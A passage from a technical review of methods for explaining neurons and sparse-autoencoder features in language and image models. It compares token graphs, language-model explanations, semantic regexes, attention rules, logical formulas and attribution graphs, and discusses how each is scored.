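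High scores may not require a trained model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that such scores fail to separate a trained transformer from a random one. Token patterns could partly explain this, since a random network's activations still depend on its input tokens. Precision also remains a problem. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) warns that a language model's average accuracy at predicting activations can mislead.

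Chanin audited six of SAEBench's measures of overall quality. The interpretability score was stable, averaging 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004 over five runs on the same SAE. Two other metrics, which test whether switching off features removes one concept and leaves others intact, failed badly. At some settings, both scores fell as the SAE trained longer. Chanin could check some metrics against artificial data in which the true features are known, but not the interpretability score, because the data contains no text. The lack of text would also prevent checking N2G this way.

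Those data come from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which generates vectors from 16,384 known features and trains SAEs on them. It also uses precision, recall and F1, but it compares each SAE feature with the true feature it matches best, so no explanation is involved. The SAEs that reconstructed the vectors most accurately weren't the ones that found the true features best. This supports measuring features directly, though in real language models the true features aren't known.

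*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) builds a different kind of token graph for each of a set of GPT-2 small features by recording which tokens occur near each other when the feature is active. Tokens don't have to pass a masking test, so a common word can enter the graph even if it doesn't affect the activation. These graphs might help to group similar features, but they aren't rules for predicting when a feature will be active.

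*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses features that have one activation for a whole 128-token passage rather than one per token, and it instructs the language model that describes them not to look for a trigger token. This should reveal topics and styles that N2G would miss. However, it tests each description on four active and four inactive passages at a time, which could easily be too few to expose a description that is too broad, the problem that led Gao and colleagues to use N2G.

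## Token patterns, rules and sentences as explanations

A neuron graph describes a neuron with exact tokens in a fixed order. Most automated methods describe neurons and features in English. Some recent work uses forms in between, such as patterns with slots for categories of words. The form of an explanation determines which behaviours it can describe and whether a program can check it without a language model.

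The feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "can't" makes a good test case. If "don't" and "can't" are single tokens, N2G would store it like this:

```
root
└── stop
    ├── don't ── end
    └── can't ── end
```

The trie correctly predicts no activation on "bus stop", but it will miss "won't stop" and "don't ever stop" if the feature also activates on those.

### Sentences written by GPT-4

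In May 2023, the same month as the longer N2G paper, OpenAI published a method with three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads texts that activate a neuron, with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and a text, and predicts the activation on each token. OpenAI calls this simulation.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is the explanation's score.

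The company ran this on all 307,200 neurons in its largest GPT-2 model. More than 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting ones. The method worked worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. This is consistent with N2G's scores, which also fall in later layers.

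Scores rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. They also rose with stronger explainer models, though GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's.

OpenAI lists several limitations that also apply to neuron graphs. These explanations describe which texts activate a neuron but not the mechanism that activates it, so they may fail on unusual text. They also don't describe the neuron's effect on later layers. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops could help later layers predict a capital letter or help count sentences.

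Huang and colleagues, who found an average F1 of 0.56 for high-scoring explanations, also tested whether the explanations held causally. If a neuron carries a concept, intervening on the neuron should change how the model handles that concept. Intervening on neurons with even the most confident explanations had little or no such effect. The team questions whether natural language is a good medium for explanations and whether single neurons are the right thing to explain. Putting the same explanations into a graph would not address the second concern.

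### How "every stop" gets a high score

OpenAI's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron and being the first to notice that explanations were too broad. A year later, he was first author of the SAE paper that used N2G to measure precision.

The problem is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. If activations are either on or off, and rarely on, then

correlation ≈ √(precision × recall)

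Suppose "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, and one "stop" in 20 activates the feature. Of the ones that activate it, three in five follow "don't" and two in five follow "can't". OpenAI's test used five texts with top activations and five random ones. Each of the top texts would contain a "stop" that activates the feature, and the random ones would probably contain no "stop".

| Explanation | Score in OpenAI's test | Precision in ordinary text | Recall in ordinary text | Score in ordinary text |
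|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every "stop" | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The test gives "every stop" the same score as the correct explanation and ranks "stop after don't" last, although "stop after don't" is far more accurate than "every stop" in ordinary text. If one of the top texts also mentioned a bus stop, the score for "every stop" would fall only to 0.91.

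### Cheaper scores for millions of features

Simulation is also expensive, because the language model has to predict an activation for every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, priced a pipeline that uses simpler questions. The group used the "stop" feature (with "won't" instead of "can't") to explain why simulation favours recall.

The pipeline treats an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and five texts, and picks those that should activate the feature. Each feature gets 50 activating texts, spread evenly over its range of activation strengths, and 20 random inactive ones. In fuzzing, every text contains marked tokens, and the model judges whether those tokens activate the feature.

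The table gives the cost per million features at the prices of the time. The two scoring rows cover only five texts per feature.

| Task | Prompt tokens per feature | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an explanation | 963 | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing | 778 | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation | 24,075 | $4,700 | $96,000 |

A detection test on all 70 texts would cost about $1,750 per million features with GPT-4o mini, still less than simulation on five texts. EleutherAI puts the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with an open Llama model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61.

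Detection rarely shows that the "every stop" explanation is too broad. Twenty random texts of 32 tokens contain 640 tokens, so if "stop" appears once per 10,000 tokens, the chance that any of the texts contains it is about 6%. In the other 94% of tests, the explanation gets a perfect score. EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision.

Fuzzing wouldn't help much either, since it puts its wrong marks on random tokens, which are seldom another "stop". The language model also recognised almost none of the wrongly marked texts. More recently, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues compared four metrics on two models in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They found fuzzing unreliable under all conditions and detection the most stable. Pipeline choices together changed the scores more than the design of the SAE did. Even when average scores were stable, the ranking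 of the best features changed with the corpus and the sample, so a leaderboard of well-explained features could mostly reflect chance.

The choice of examples also affects the explanation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the full version of EleutherAI's pipeline. Explanations based on the strongest examples tended to be specific and to miss weaker activations, while sampling from the whole range could make them too broad to be meaningful. For the "stop" feature, the strongest examples might all contain "don't stop", and the weakest might include a few stray activations on "bus stop". The two versions of N2G differ in the same way.

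### Tests on close negatives

A better test would use texts that nearly activate the feature. A language model can supply them by writing texts that fit the explanation, as in Huang and colleagues' search for false alarms. Given the explanation "every stop", the model would probably write about bus stops and stopping a car, and the feature would stay inactive. EleutherAI tried this on 300 explanations, with ten texts for each, and a significant fraction failed to produce texts that activated the feature. The writing model may have caused some of these failures, so a bad score doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong.

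EleutherAI also tried texts that activate a similar feature, one whose decoder direction points nearly the same way. An SAE with a feature for "don't stop" may well have another for "stop" at the end of a bus route. But the method didn't fully account for similar features that are active together, and EleutherAI reported the results in an appendix.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) make close negatives central to the evaluation. They use similarity to find sentences that resemble activating ones but don't activate the feature. In the "stop" example, "every stop" has a precision of about 1 on ten activating texts and ten random ones. Its precision would drop to 0.5 if the ten inactive texts all contained "stop" in the wrong context.

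Ma and colleagues report that this evaluation exposes biases in existing methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. They also report that breaking each explanation into components and refining it repeatedly through a tree of candidates both improve explanations.

The weakness of such a test is its measure of similarity. Sentences similar to "don't stop the music" could easily be about music and not contain "stop", and then the explanation "every stop" would pass again. A trie offers a more direct way to find hard cases, because a program can search for "stop" and keep the places where the word before it isn't in the trie.

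*SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, designs experiments to test them, and refines them based on the activations. It reports significantly better scores than earlier methods at predicting activations and generating activating text. For example, an agent could test whether a feature responds to every "stop" or only to "stop" after "don't" by trying the sentence "The bus will stop here."

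Instructions to a language-model judge are a weaker safeguard. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs its judge to be conservative about vague explanations such as "things" or "important words". This should catch empty descriptions, but it wouldn't apply to "the word stop", which isn't vague.

### Structure or meaning?

The argument for N2G's structure is that a trie predicts a neuron's activations without a language model to interpret it, so a bad score can only mean that the explanation is wrong. When the explanation is a sentence, a bad score could also mean that the language model misapplied it.

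Testing precision on ordinary text also costs far less with a trie. Detection on a million tokens would take 6,250 prompts, each containing five 32-token texts. At EleutherAI's price for GPT-4o mini, that would cost about $0.78 per feature, or $780,000 for a million features.

Sentences are also harder to search and compare. Neuronpedia has three explanations for one Gemma feature, each from a different language model: "structured data representations and hierarchical relationships", "Tree structures and hierarchical relationships" and "tree levels and nodes". A search for "tree" finds only two of them, and the longest and shortest share no words except "and". Using another language model to compare their meanings should work better, but someone would again have to judge whether that model is right.

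One argument for explaining neurons in sentences is that exact tokens often fail to capture the meaning a neuron responds to. The explanation "Stop, when someone refuses to or is unable to" covers "won't stop", "couldn't stop" and "never stops" without listing them, and perhaps the same idea in French, while a trie would need an example of each.

But a sentence can also describe something more meaningful than what the feature detects. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* concludes that, in the settings it studies, SAEs can favour simple cues that occur alongside reasoning. The label "reasoning" sounds right for such a feature and fits most of the examples, but a list of the cues would be more accurate.

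### Patterns with slots for categories

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) propose a notation that can express both exact words and categories. They based it on regular expressions, which programmers use to search text for patterns. To develop it, they surveyed thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added components until the notation could describe all of them.

| Component | Example | What it matches |
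|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol stop:]` | The exact string "stop" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme stop:]` | "stop", "stops", "stopped", "stopping" |
| Field | `[:field vehicles:]` | Any word for a vehicle |
| Context | `@{:context travel:}([:symbol stop:])` | "stop" in a text about travel |
| Sequence | `[:symbol bus:][:symbol stop:]` | "bus stop" |
| Alternatives | `[:symbol stop:]\|[:symbol halt:]` | Either word |
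| Optional part | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:symbol stop:]` | "a stop" or "a red stop" |

The "stop" feature could be written as `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol can't:])[:symbol stop:]`, which matches the same phrases as the trie. If the feature also activates on similar phrases, `[:field negated auxiliary verbs:][:lexeme stop:]` would cover "won't stop" and "isn't stopping". Both patterns show which part is a fixed word and which is a category.

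A program can apply symbols by itself, and it can apply lexemes if it has a dictionary of word forms. Fields and contexts normally need a language model to decide what matches, so the notation loses N2G's main advantage when it goes beyond exact words. It also has no direct equivalent of N2G's ignore node, though a context can describe the earlier text in general terms.

Boggust and colleagues compared these patterns with two kinds of English description, using 100 features from each layer of three sets of SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o mini wrote and scored all the descriptions. The simpler English method, based on OpenAI's, gave GPT-4o mini the top five texts as lists of tokens and activations. The other, based on EleutherAI's, gave it 20 texts with the active tokens marked. The patterns were based on ten texts.

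The paper concludes that the patterns are as accurate as English, but the evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Of the 18 comparisons (six metrics on three sets of features), the paper lists only five in which a statistical test showed that the patterns were no more than 5% worse than English. In the other 13, the test didn't rule out a larger gap, though this doesn't mean there was one. The patterns scored significantly higher than the simpler English method in nine comparisons.

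The clearer gains are in length and consistency. The median pattern has 41 characters, compared with 55 for the simpler English method and 139 for the longer one. To test consistency, the team took five random features from each layer of GPT-2 small and generated five descriptions of each from different samples of activating texts. The patterns were identical in 33.6% of comparisons, compared with 12.2% for the simpler English method and none for the longer one. Greater consistency would help in finding duplicate features, but about two-thirds of the pattern comparisons still didn't match. Several patterns can also describe the same feature, so a mismatch doesn't prove that two features differ.

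The components also give a rough measure of complexity. Across 1,000 features per layer, patterns in later layers had more components and more fields. This supports Foote and colleagues' view that neurons in later layers respond to more abstract things, although the result is for features in other models.

Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people understood the patterns. They gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 GPT-2 features and asked for three phrases that would activate each feature and one near miss that wouldn't. The score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. On nine of the 12 features, people did at least as well with the pattern as with the English description.

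One of these features responds to variants of "expected to". The English description added that the phrase indicates anticipation, so a participant offered a sentence about the meaning of the phrase as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly. The pattern, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, ruled out this mistake. But the pattern for days of the week led people to write single words like "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly, while the English description prompted full sentences. The study used features for which both descriptions were accurate, so it doesn't show how misleading an inaccurate pattern would be.

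The notation does not solve polysemanticity either. It can join two unrelated meanings with an "or", but for features that mix many meanings it produces a long, incoherent list of symbols.

### Rules from attention weights

All of these methods infer an explanation from examples, but Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) start from the model's weights in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained an SAE on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small. A head is one of several units in an attention layer that each read from earlier positions. They then expressed each SAE feature in terms of the head's input features.

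At a given token, the head reads from each position i with a weight a_i. In simplified form, an output feature's activation is

activation = σ(Σ a_i v_i), where a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

The attention score s_i measures how strongly the current token directs attention to position i. The value score v_i measures how much the content at that position raises or lowers the output feature. The weights a_i sum to 1, so a larger weight on one position leaves less for the others.

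This leads to three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule such as "[don't] … [stop]" activates the feature when the second token comes anywhere after the first.
- An absence rule lowers the activation when a certain earlier token is present.
- A counting rule makes the activation depend on how often a token has occurred, or on whether one token is more frequent than another.

A skip-gram can have a gap of any length between its tokens, which N2G's trie can't represent. So a rule for "don't" followed later by "stop" matches "don't ever stop", but it also matches "I don't know where the trains stop".

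Absence rules account for the suppressors that N2G ignores. One feature in the paper responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but "twitter" suppresses this response. In an example with invented numbers, "://" has an attention score of 2 and a value score of 5, "twitter" has 3 and −1, and five other tokens have 0 for both.

| Text before "com" | Weight on "://" | Weight on "twitter" | Activation |
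|---|---|---|---|
| Without "twitter" | 0.60 | none | 3.0 |
| With "twitter" | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.5 |

Most of the drop comes from "twitter" drawing attention away from "://". Even if "twitter" had a value score of 0, it would reduce the activation to 1.1.

To find the rules for a feature, Friedman and colleagues take the 100 input features with the highest value scores and pair each with the 100 input features that attend to it most strongly. They then rank these 10,000 pairs, either by their scores or by a gradient that measures each pair's effect on the feature's activation in a small set of texts.

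They modelled their test on N2G's, using precision, recall and F1 to measure how well the rules predict when a feature is active. For each feature, they took the 100 texts with its highest activations and 100 with no activation, then used half to build the rules and half to test them. They conclude that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, though scores are lower in later layers.

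That standard is fairly lenient. Since half of the test texts are active, a rule that always predicts an activation gets an F1 of 0.67. The inactive texts are random, so they are unlikely to contain "don't" followed by "stop". The test would therefore rarely expose a skip-gram that matches too much. A set of rules that predicts nothing gets a precision of 1, which can raise the average when there are few rules. A set of 100 rules, though easy for a program to run, is also hard for a person to read as an explanation.

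It is unclear how common absence rules are, because Friedman and colleagues variously put the share of features with them at more than a quarter, more than a third and a majority. They do show the effect in the first layer, where adding the suppressing token to the start of a text lowered the feature's activation and adding more copies lowered it further. Between 5% and 25% of texts with the skip-gram also contained a suppressor. They found only a few counting rules, including one for a feature whose activation tends to be higher when "games" occurs several times.

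These rules apply to attention features, so they don't directly describe the MLP neurons that N2G explains. The rules refer to tokens only in the first layer, because in later layers their inputs are features that also need to be explained.

### The best possible formula

Researchers who study image models often describe a neuron with a logical formula over labelled concepts, such as "(cat OR car) AND white". They need images in which someone has labelled the pixels that belong to each concept. A formula's score is its intersection over union, or IoU. In terms of the earlier counts, this is

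IoU = correct predictions / (correct predictions + false alarms + misses)

IoU ranks explanations in the same order as F1, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

There are far too many formulas to try them all, so earlier methods used beam search, which extends a handful of the best formulas by one concept at a time. The "stop" example shows how this can fail. Suppose a million tokens contain 100 uses of "stop", 600 of "don't" and 400 of "can't", and the feature is active on three tokens with "don't" before them and two with "can't". If the search adds concepts one by one, from left to right, the correct formula is

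(after "don't" OR after "can't") AND "stop"

The full formula would reach an IoU of 1, but its first half has an IoU of only 0.005 (5/1,000), while "stop" alone has 0.05 and "stop AND after don't" has 0.6. Beam search will therefore drop the first half early and end with an IoU of 0.6.

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents an algorithm that can't make this mistake. For every partial formula, it calculates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension could reach. It discards a formula only if its highest possible IoU is below one that another formula is guaranteed to reach. The formula that remains at the end is the best one of the allowed length, typically three concepts joined by OR, AND or AND NOT.

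On a dataset with 1,198 overlapping concepts, beam search missed the best explanation for 9% of units in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. Where the two searches disagreed, the average IoU rose only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet. La Rosa and Gilpin treat units below 0.04 as uninterpretable. The guarantee is that no other allowed formula scores higher, but the best one may still describe the unit poorly.

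Some of the explanations differ in meaning more than in score. For one unit, beam search found "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit responds to ball pits only outside dining rooms. The dataset doesn't support that reading, because none of its images contain both a ball pit and a dining room. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score but applies the exception only to flowers.

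The search took an average of 5,768 seconds per unit on this dataset, compared with 123 seconds for a beam search that used part of the same method. At that rate, searching N2G's 18,432 neurons would take more than three years on one machine. The search would probably be even slower on text, because the algorithm relies on locations that have exactly one label, and a word can have many at once (a verb, a negation, part of a question). La Rosa and Gilpin haven't tested it on language models.

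### Matching the form to the neuron

A list or a trie is enough to explain neurons that respond to particular tokens, and a simple test can find those that need only a list. EleutherAI takes features with at most 20 distinct tokens among their stronger activations and puts each token into a string of 19 random ones. If the feature is still active, it doesn't depend on context and a list of tokens describes it fully. Earlier layers of GPT-2 have a substantial share of such features. The "stop" feature would fail this test, so it needs at least a trie.

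Semantic regexes suit features with fixed syntax and variable content. For example, Gao and colleagues' feature that mostly responds to digits might be described much better by a number field with the right punctuation around it than by a graph of exact tokens. Explaining suppression requires something like an absence rule, which so far exists only for attention features.

Abstract neurons need sentences as explanations, but it helps to know when a sentence adds anything to a token pattern. OpenAI's researchers found some of their less trivial neurons, including ones for similes, by comparing explanations with a baseline that only looks up tokens. Comparing explanations with a neuron graph would be a stricter test. If a sentence does no better than the graph on similar text that doesn't activate the neuron, the reader may be supplying the sentence's extra meaning.

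Some features are hard to explain by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. They therefore score explanations of a feature's effects by altering the feature while the model generates text, then measuring how much that text raises the probability a language model assigns to the explanation. For such a feature, a graph of input tokens could be large and accurate without showing that the feature has a simple function.

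These recommendations rest on separate experiments with different models, units and test texts. None of the studies compares a neuron graph with a sentence or a semantic regex for the same neuron. Gao and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 would be a natural place to start such a comparison, because both N2G and EleutherAI's pipeline have already run on SAEs for that model. The graph, regex and sentence should all come from the same examples, since a sentence based on 20 texts could beat a graph based on ten just because it used more texts.

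## Graphs that link neurons by attribution

Most of the explanations so far describe what makes a single neuron or feature activate. They don't show which earlier neurons caused the activation or what effect it has. For example, comparing neuron graphs can't confirm Foote and colleagues' idea that the layer 4 neuron for imports of Python packages combines several earlier ones. Testing this idea requires a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose edges measure how much one neuron contributes to another.

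### Three meanings of an edge

Researchers link tokens or neurons for quite different reasons, and the resulting graphs can look much the same on the page.

| Graph | Nodes | What an edge means |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron graph (N2G) | Tokens | The tokens belong to a pattern that activates one neuron |
| Co-activation graph | Neurons | The neurons are active on the same examples |
| Attribution graph | Neurons or features | One neuron contributes to the other's activation |

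N2G's list of similar neuron pairs is close to a co-activation graph, since neurons with matching token sets tend to be active in the same places. Such neurons may have a common cause without influencing each other.

Here is an invented example. W is 1 on the token "wine" and 0 elsewhere, and M is 1 if the text is about a meal. Neuron A is in an early layer, and B and C are in a later one:

A = ReLU(5W)

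B = ReLU(4W)

C = ReLU(6M − A)

| Token and text | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wine", about a meal | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| "wine", other text | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| another token, about a meal | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| another token, other text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons A and B are always active together, so a co-activation graph links them. But B responds to the token directly, and its activation stays at 4 when A is switched off. A and C are never strongly active on the same token, but A strongly suppresses C. In a text about a meal, switching A off raises C's activation on "wine" from 1 to 6. An attribution graph would link A to C with a negative edge and leave A and B unconnected.

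### Working out an edge

The usual estimate of how much a source neuron s contributes to a target neuron t is

edge = a_s × ∂a_t / ∂a_s

This is the source's activation multiplied by the gradient of the target's activation with respect to it. Suppose the target computes

a_t = ReLU(2a₁ + 0.5a₂ − 3a₃ − 1)

and the three earlier neurons have activations of 3, 4 and 1.

| Earlier neuron | Activation | Gradient | Edge |
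|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | −3 |

The edges add up to 5, and the bias of −1 brings the total to the target's activation of 4. Neuron 2 is the most active of the three but contributes only a third as much as neuron 1.

In a transformer, the gradient comes from the dot product of the source's output vector and the target's input weights. If the output vector is (1, 0, 2) and the input weights are (2, 5, 0), the gradient is 1 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 2 × 0 = 2. When the neurons are at different token positions, an attention head has to carry the signal, so the gradient also depends on how strongly the head attends to the source's position.

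The gradient may also include indirect effects. Suppose raising neuron 1 by one unit also raises neuron 2 by one unit. The total gradient from neuron 1 to the target is then 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, which gives an edge of 7.5. But neuron 2 has its own edge to the target, so the graph would count the extra 1.5 twice. Blocking the gradient at the neurons in between leaves only the direct effect of 6.

The target can also be one of the model's outputs. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the same formula estimates how much a neuron raises or lowers that score.

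### Checking an edge by intervention

As with tokens, a gradient may not match the effect of removing the source. Based on the edge from neuron 1 in the example, switching that neuron off would lower the target's activation by 6. But the sum inside the ReLU would fall to −2 and the activation to 0, so the drop would be only 4.

Inactive targets cause larger errors. The "bass" neuron from an earlier example computed ReLU(8B − 7F), so its activation was 1 in texts about fishing. The edge from F is −7, and removing F raises the activation by 7. If the weight were −9, the neuron would be inactive and its gradient would be 0. The edge would then also be 0, even though removing F would raise the activation from 0 to 8. The graph therefore omits suppression that is strong enough to make the neuron inactive. Gradients can also miss redundant neurons, for the same reason that they miss redundant tokens.

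Attention is another source of error. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) traced how a small language model at Anthropic completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". They treated the attention patterns as fixed to keep the calculation linear, so their graph accounts for the information that attention moves between tokens, but not for what made attention move it. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to.

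To check an edge, researchers can change the source's activation in the real model, rerun the rest of the model and see whether the target changes as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues did this by reversing the sign of whole groups of features. The effects were generally in the direction the graphs predicted, with some deviations. But they held the attention patterns fixed, as they had when building the graphs, so these interventions couldn't reveal any effects the graphs had missed by leaving out changes in attention.

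One of their tests used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph has separate paths for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, and suppressing the features for a final 9 changed it to 91. Both times only the last digit changed, as the graph implies. Adding the remaining digit to itself doesn't explain both results, because 9 + 9 ends in 8 but 6 + 6 ends in 2, not 1.

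### Summit and NeuroCartography

Attribution graphs of neurons are older than N2G. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) built them for InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Each node is a channel, a detector that the network applies at every position in an image. *Summit* calls these channels neurons.

Summit builds one graph for each category by counting over all of its images:

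1. For each image, it takes every channel's highest activation anywhere in the image. In each layer, it records the most active channels until they make up 3% of the layer's total. A channel's importance is the number of images in which it makes this list.
2. For each channel, it measures how much every channel in the previous layer contributed, taking the highest value anywhere in the image. It records the top five contributors. An edge's weight is the number of images in which the source was among those five.
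3. It runs Personalized PageRank, a version of an algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives high scores to channels that have strong links to other important channels. It then keeps the top-scoring channels in each layer until they account for 7.5% of the layer's total score.

The contribution in the second step is the source's activation multiplied by the weights that connect the two channels, so it is close to the attribution edge defined above. However, the vote count ignores the size of each contribution. A source that supplies 60% of a channel's activation and one that supplies 10% each get one vote if both are in the top five. Negative contributions will rarely get any votes, so the graphs are unlikely to show suppression.

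Users see a column of layers in which a synthetic image represents each channel. Hovering over a channel shows ten image patches that activate it strongly. The graph for the tench, a fish, contains many channels for fingers, hands and people, but no channels for fish or scales until a middle layer. Hohman and colleagues found that most of the training photos showed a person holding the fish. The graph for the lionfish, which has venomous spines, has no channels for people. Its channels are mostly for textures such as stripes and quills.

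These comparisons are good evidence that the classifier associates tench with people, which the training photos readily explain. The comparisons are weaker evidence of how much each prediction depends on the hands. Someone could test this by switching off the channels for hands and fingers and checking whether the classifier still recognises tench.

Summit also revealed five channels that were highly active whatever the image contained, including one that responds to the image's frame. Hohman and colleagues removed these channels and rebuilt all the graphs, because the high activation made them look important in many categories where they weren't.

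Two years later, *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) added a way to group similar neurons, so that a reader sees one node for "dog face" instead of several. The method finds the 200 images that activate each neuron most. The similarity of two neurons is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on either list. For example, two neurons that share 36 images have a similarity of 36/364, or about 0.1.

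Comparing every pair would take too long in a large network, so Park and colleagues use hashing, which assigns neurons to buckets in such a way that similar ones usually share a bucket. The computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons instead of its square. Two neurons with similarity s end up in the same preliminary group with probability

1 − (1 − s³)²⁰⁰⁰

This is about 86% for the pair above, so the first step is very permissive. It could easily group car neurons with road neurons, because cars and roads appear in the same photos. A second step therefore compares where in the image the neurons are active. This should separate car neurons from road neurons, because they respond to different regions.

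NeuroCartography shows co-activation and contribution in separate views. One view places neurons near each other if the same images activate them. Neurons for watermarks form a cluster far from the others in this view, because a watermark can appear on any kind of photo. Another view draws edges between groups of neurons, using Summit's measure of influence averaged over the neurons in each group.

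Users can also click on a group to activate it artificially, without any input image, and see which later groups respond. Activating "dog face" leads to more specific groups such as "furry dog face". This intervention is unusual because it sets the group's activations to 1 at every position in an otherwise empty network, which no real photo would do.

Park and colleagues tested the groups on 244 crowd workers, who looked at patches for six neurons and picked the neurons that belonged together. Most sets contained one unrelated neuron. Workers wrongly included it 11.8% of the time for NeuroCartography's groups and 6.1% for groups made by hand. When all six neurons were random, workers made a false selection 30.6% of the time. The groups therefore make sense to people, but this test doesn't cover the edges. NeuroCartography also assigns each whole neuron to a group, so it can't divide a polysemantic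 neuron among several concepts.

### Neuron circuits in Llama

For language models, most recent work has used learned features as nodes, on the assumption that neurons are too polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The team, from Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a small part of the model that accounts for its behaviour on some task.

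Their main task was subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and they measured success by the difference between the two logits. They ranked the neurons by attribution using 300 training pairs for each of four sentence types, kept the highest-ranking ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

The test replaces the activation of every neuron outside the circuit with its average over a dataset. If m is the resulting logit difference, then

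faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where "none" means that every neuron has its average activation. Suppose the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with all neurons averaged and 4.8 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then 3.8/4 = 0.95. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula but averages the circuit and leaves everything else intact. Despite its name, it should be close to 0. A high value would mean that the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit.

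About 200 neurons, a tiny fraction of the model's total, gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. The circuits were about as small as those made from SAE features.

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured SAEs. First, those comparisons used the outputs of MLP layers, which combine the neurons' output vectors. Using the neurons' activations instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the comparisons calculated attribution with integrated gradients, which left neurons slightly behind SAEs. Another method, RelP, closed the gap and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

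RelP changes how the gradient passes through the nonlinear parts of the model so that contributions add up properly. Llama's neurons use the SiLU function, which multiplies x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1. For x = 2, the output is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. The true gradient is 1.09, and multiplying it by x gives 2.18, which is more than the output. RelP treats σ(x) as a constant, so the gradient is 0.88 and the contribution is 1.76, equal to the output.

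RelP also has a rule for gated neurons, which multiply two numbers together. If those numbers are 3 and 4, the activation is 12, but the gradient method attributes 12 to each number, or 24 in total. RelP halves both attributions so that they add up to 12. These changes affect only the attribution, and the faithfulness tests run on the original model.

To compare edges, Arora and colleagues convert each one into a share of the target's effect on the output:

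flow = (edge / target's activation) × target's attribution to the output

In the earlier example, the target had an activation of 4 and incoming edges of 6, 2 and −3. If the target contributes 10 to the output, the flows along those edges are 15, 5 and −7.5, and the bias accounts for the remaining −2.5. Edges from anywhere in the model can then be ranked by flow on one scale.

The edges are much less sparse than the nodes. With the 1,000 highest-ranking neurons, the team needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. The paper calls this 10% of the candidates, although its count of up to 500,000 candidates per example would make it 20%. A graph with that many edges is too large to read edge by edge. Measuring only direct effects worked better than including indirect ones.

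The second task asks for the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. The pipeline found 257 neurons with high attribution, and the team picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

Anthropic's researchers had found the same categories in a different model using learned features. Arora and colleagues call the match striking, but it would be more striking if the groups had come out of all 257 neurons, because someone who knows the earlier result can easily pick neurons that fit it.

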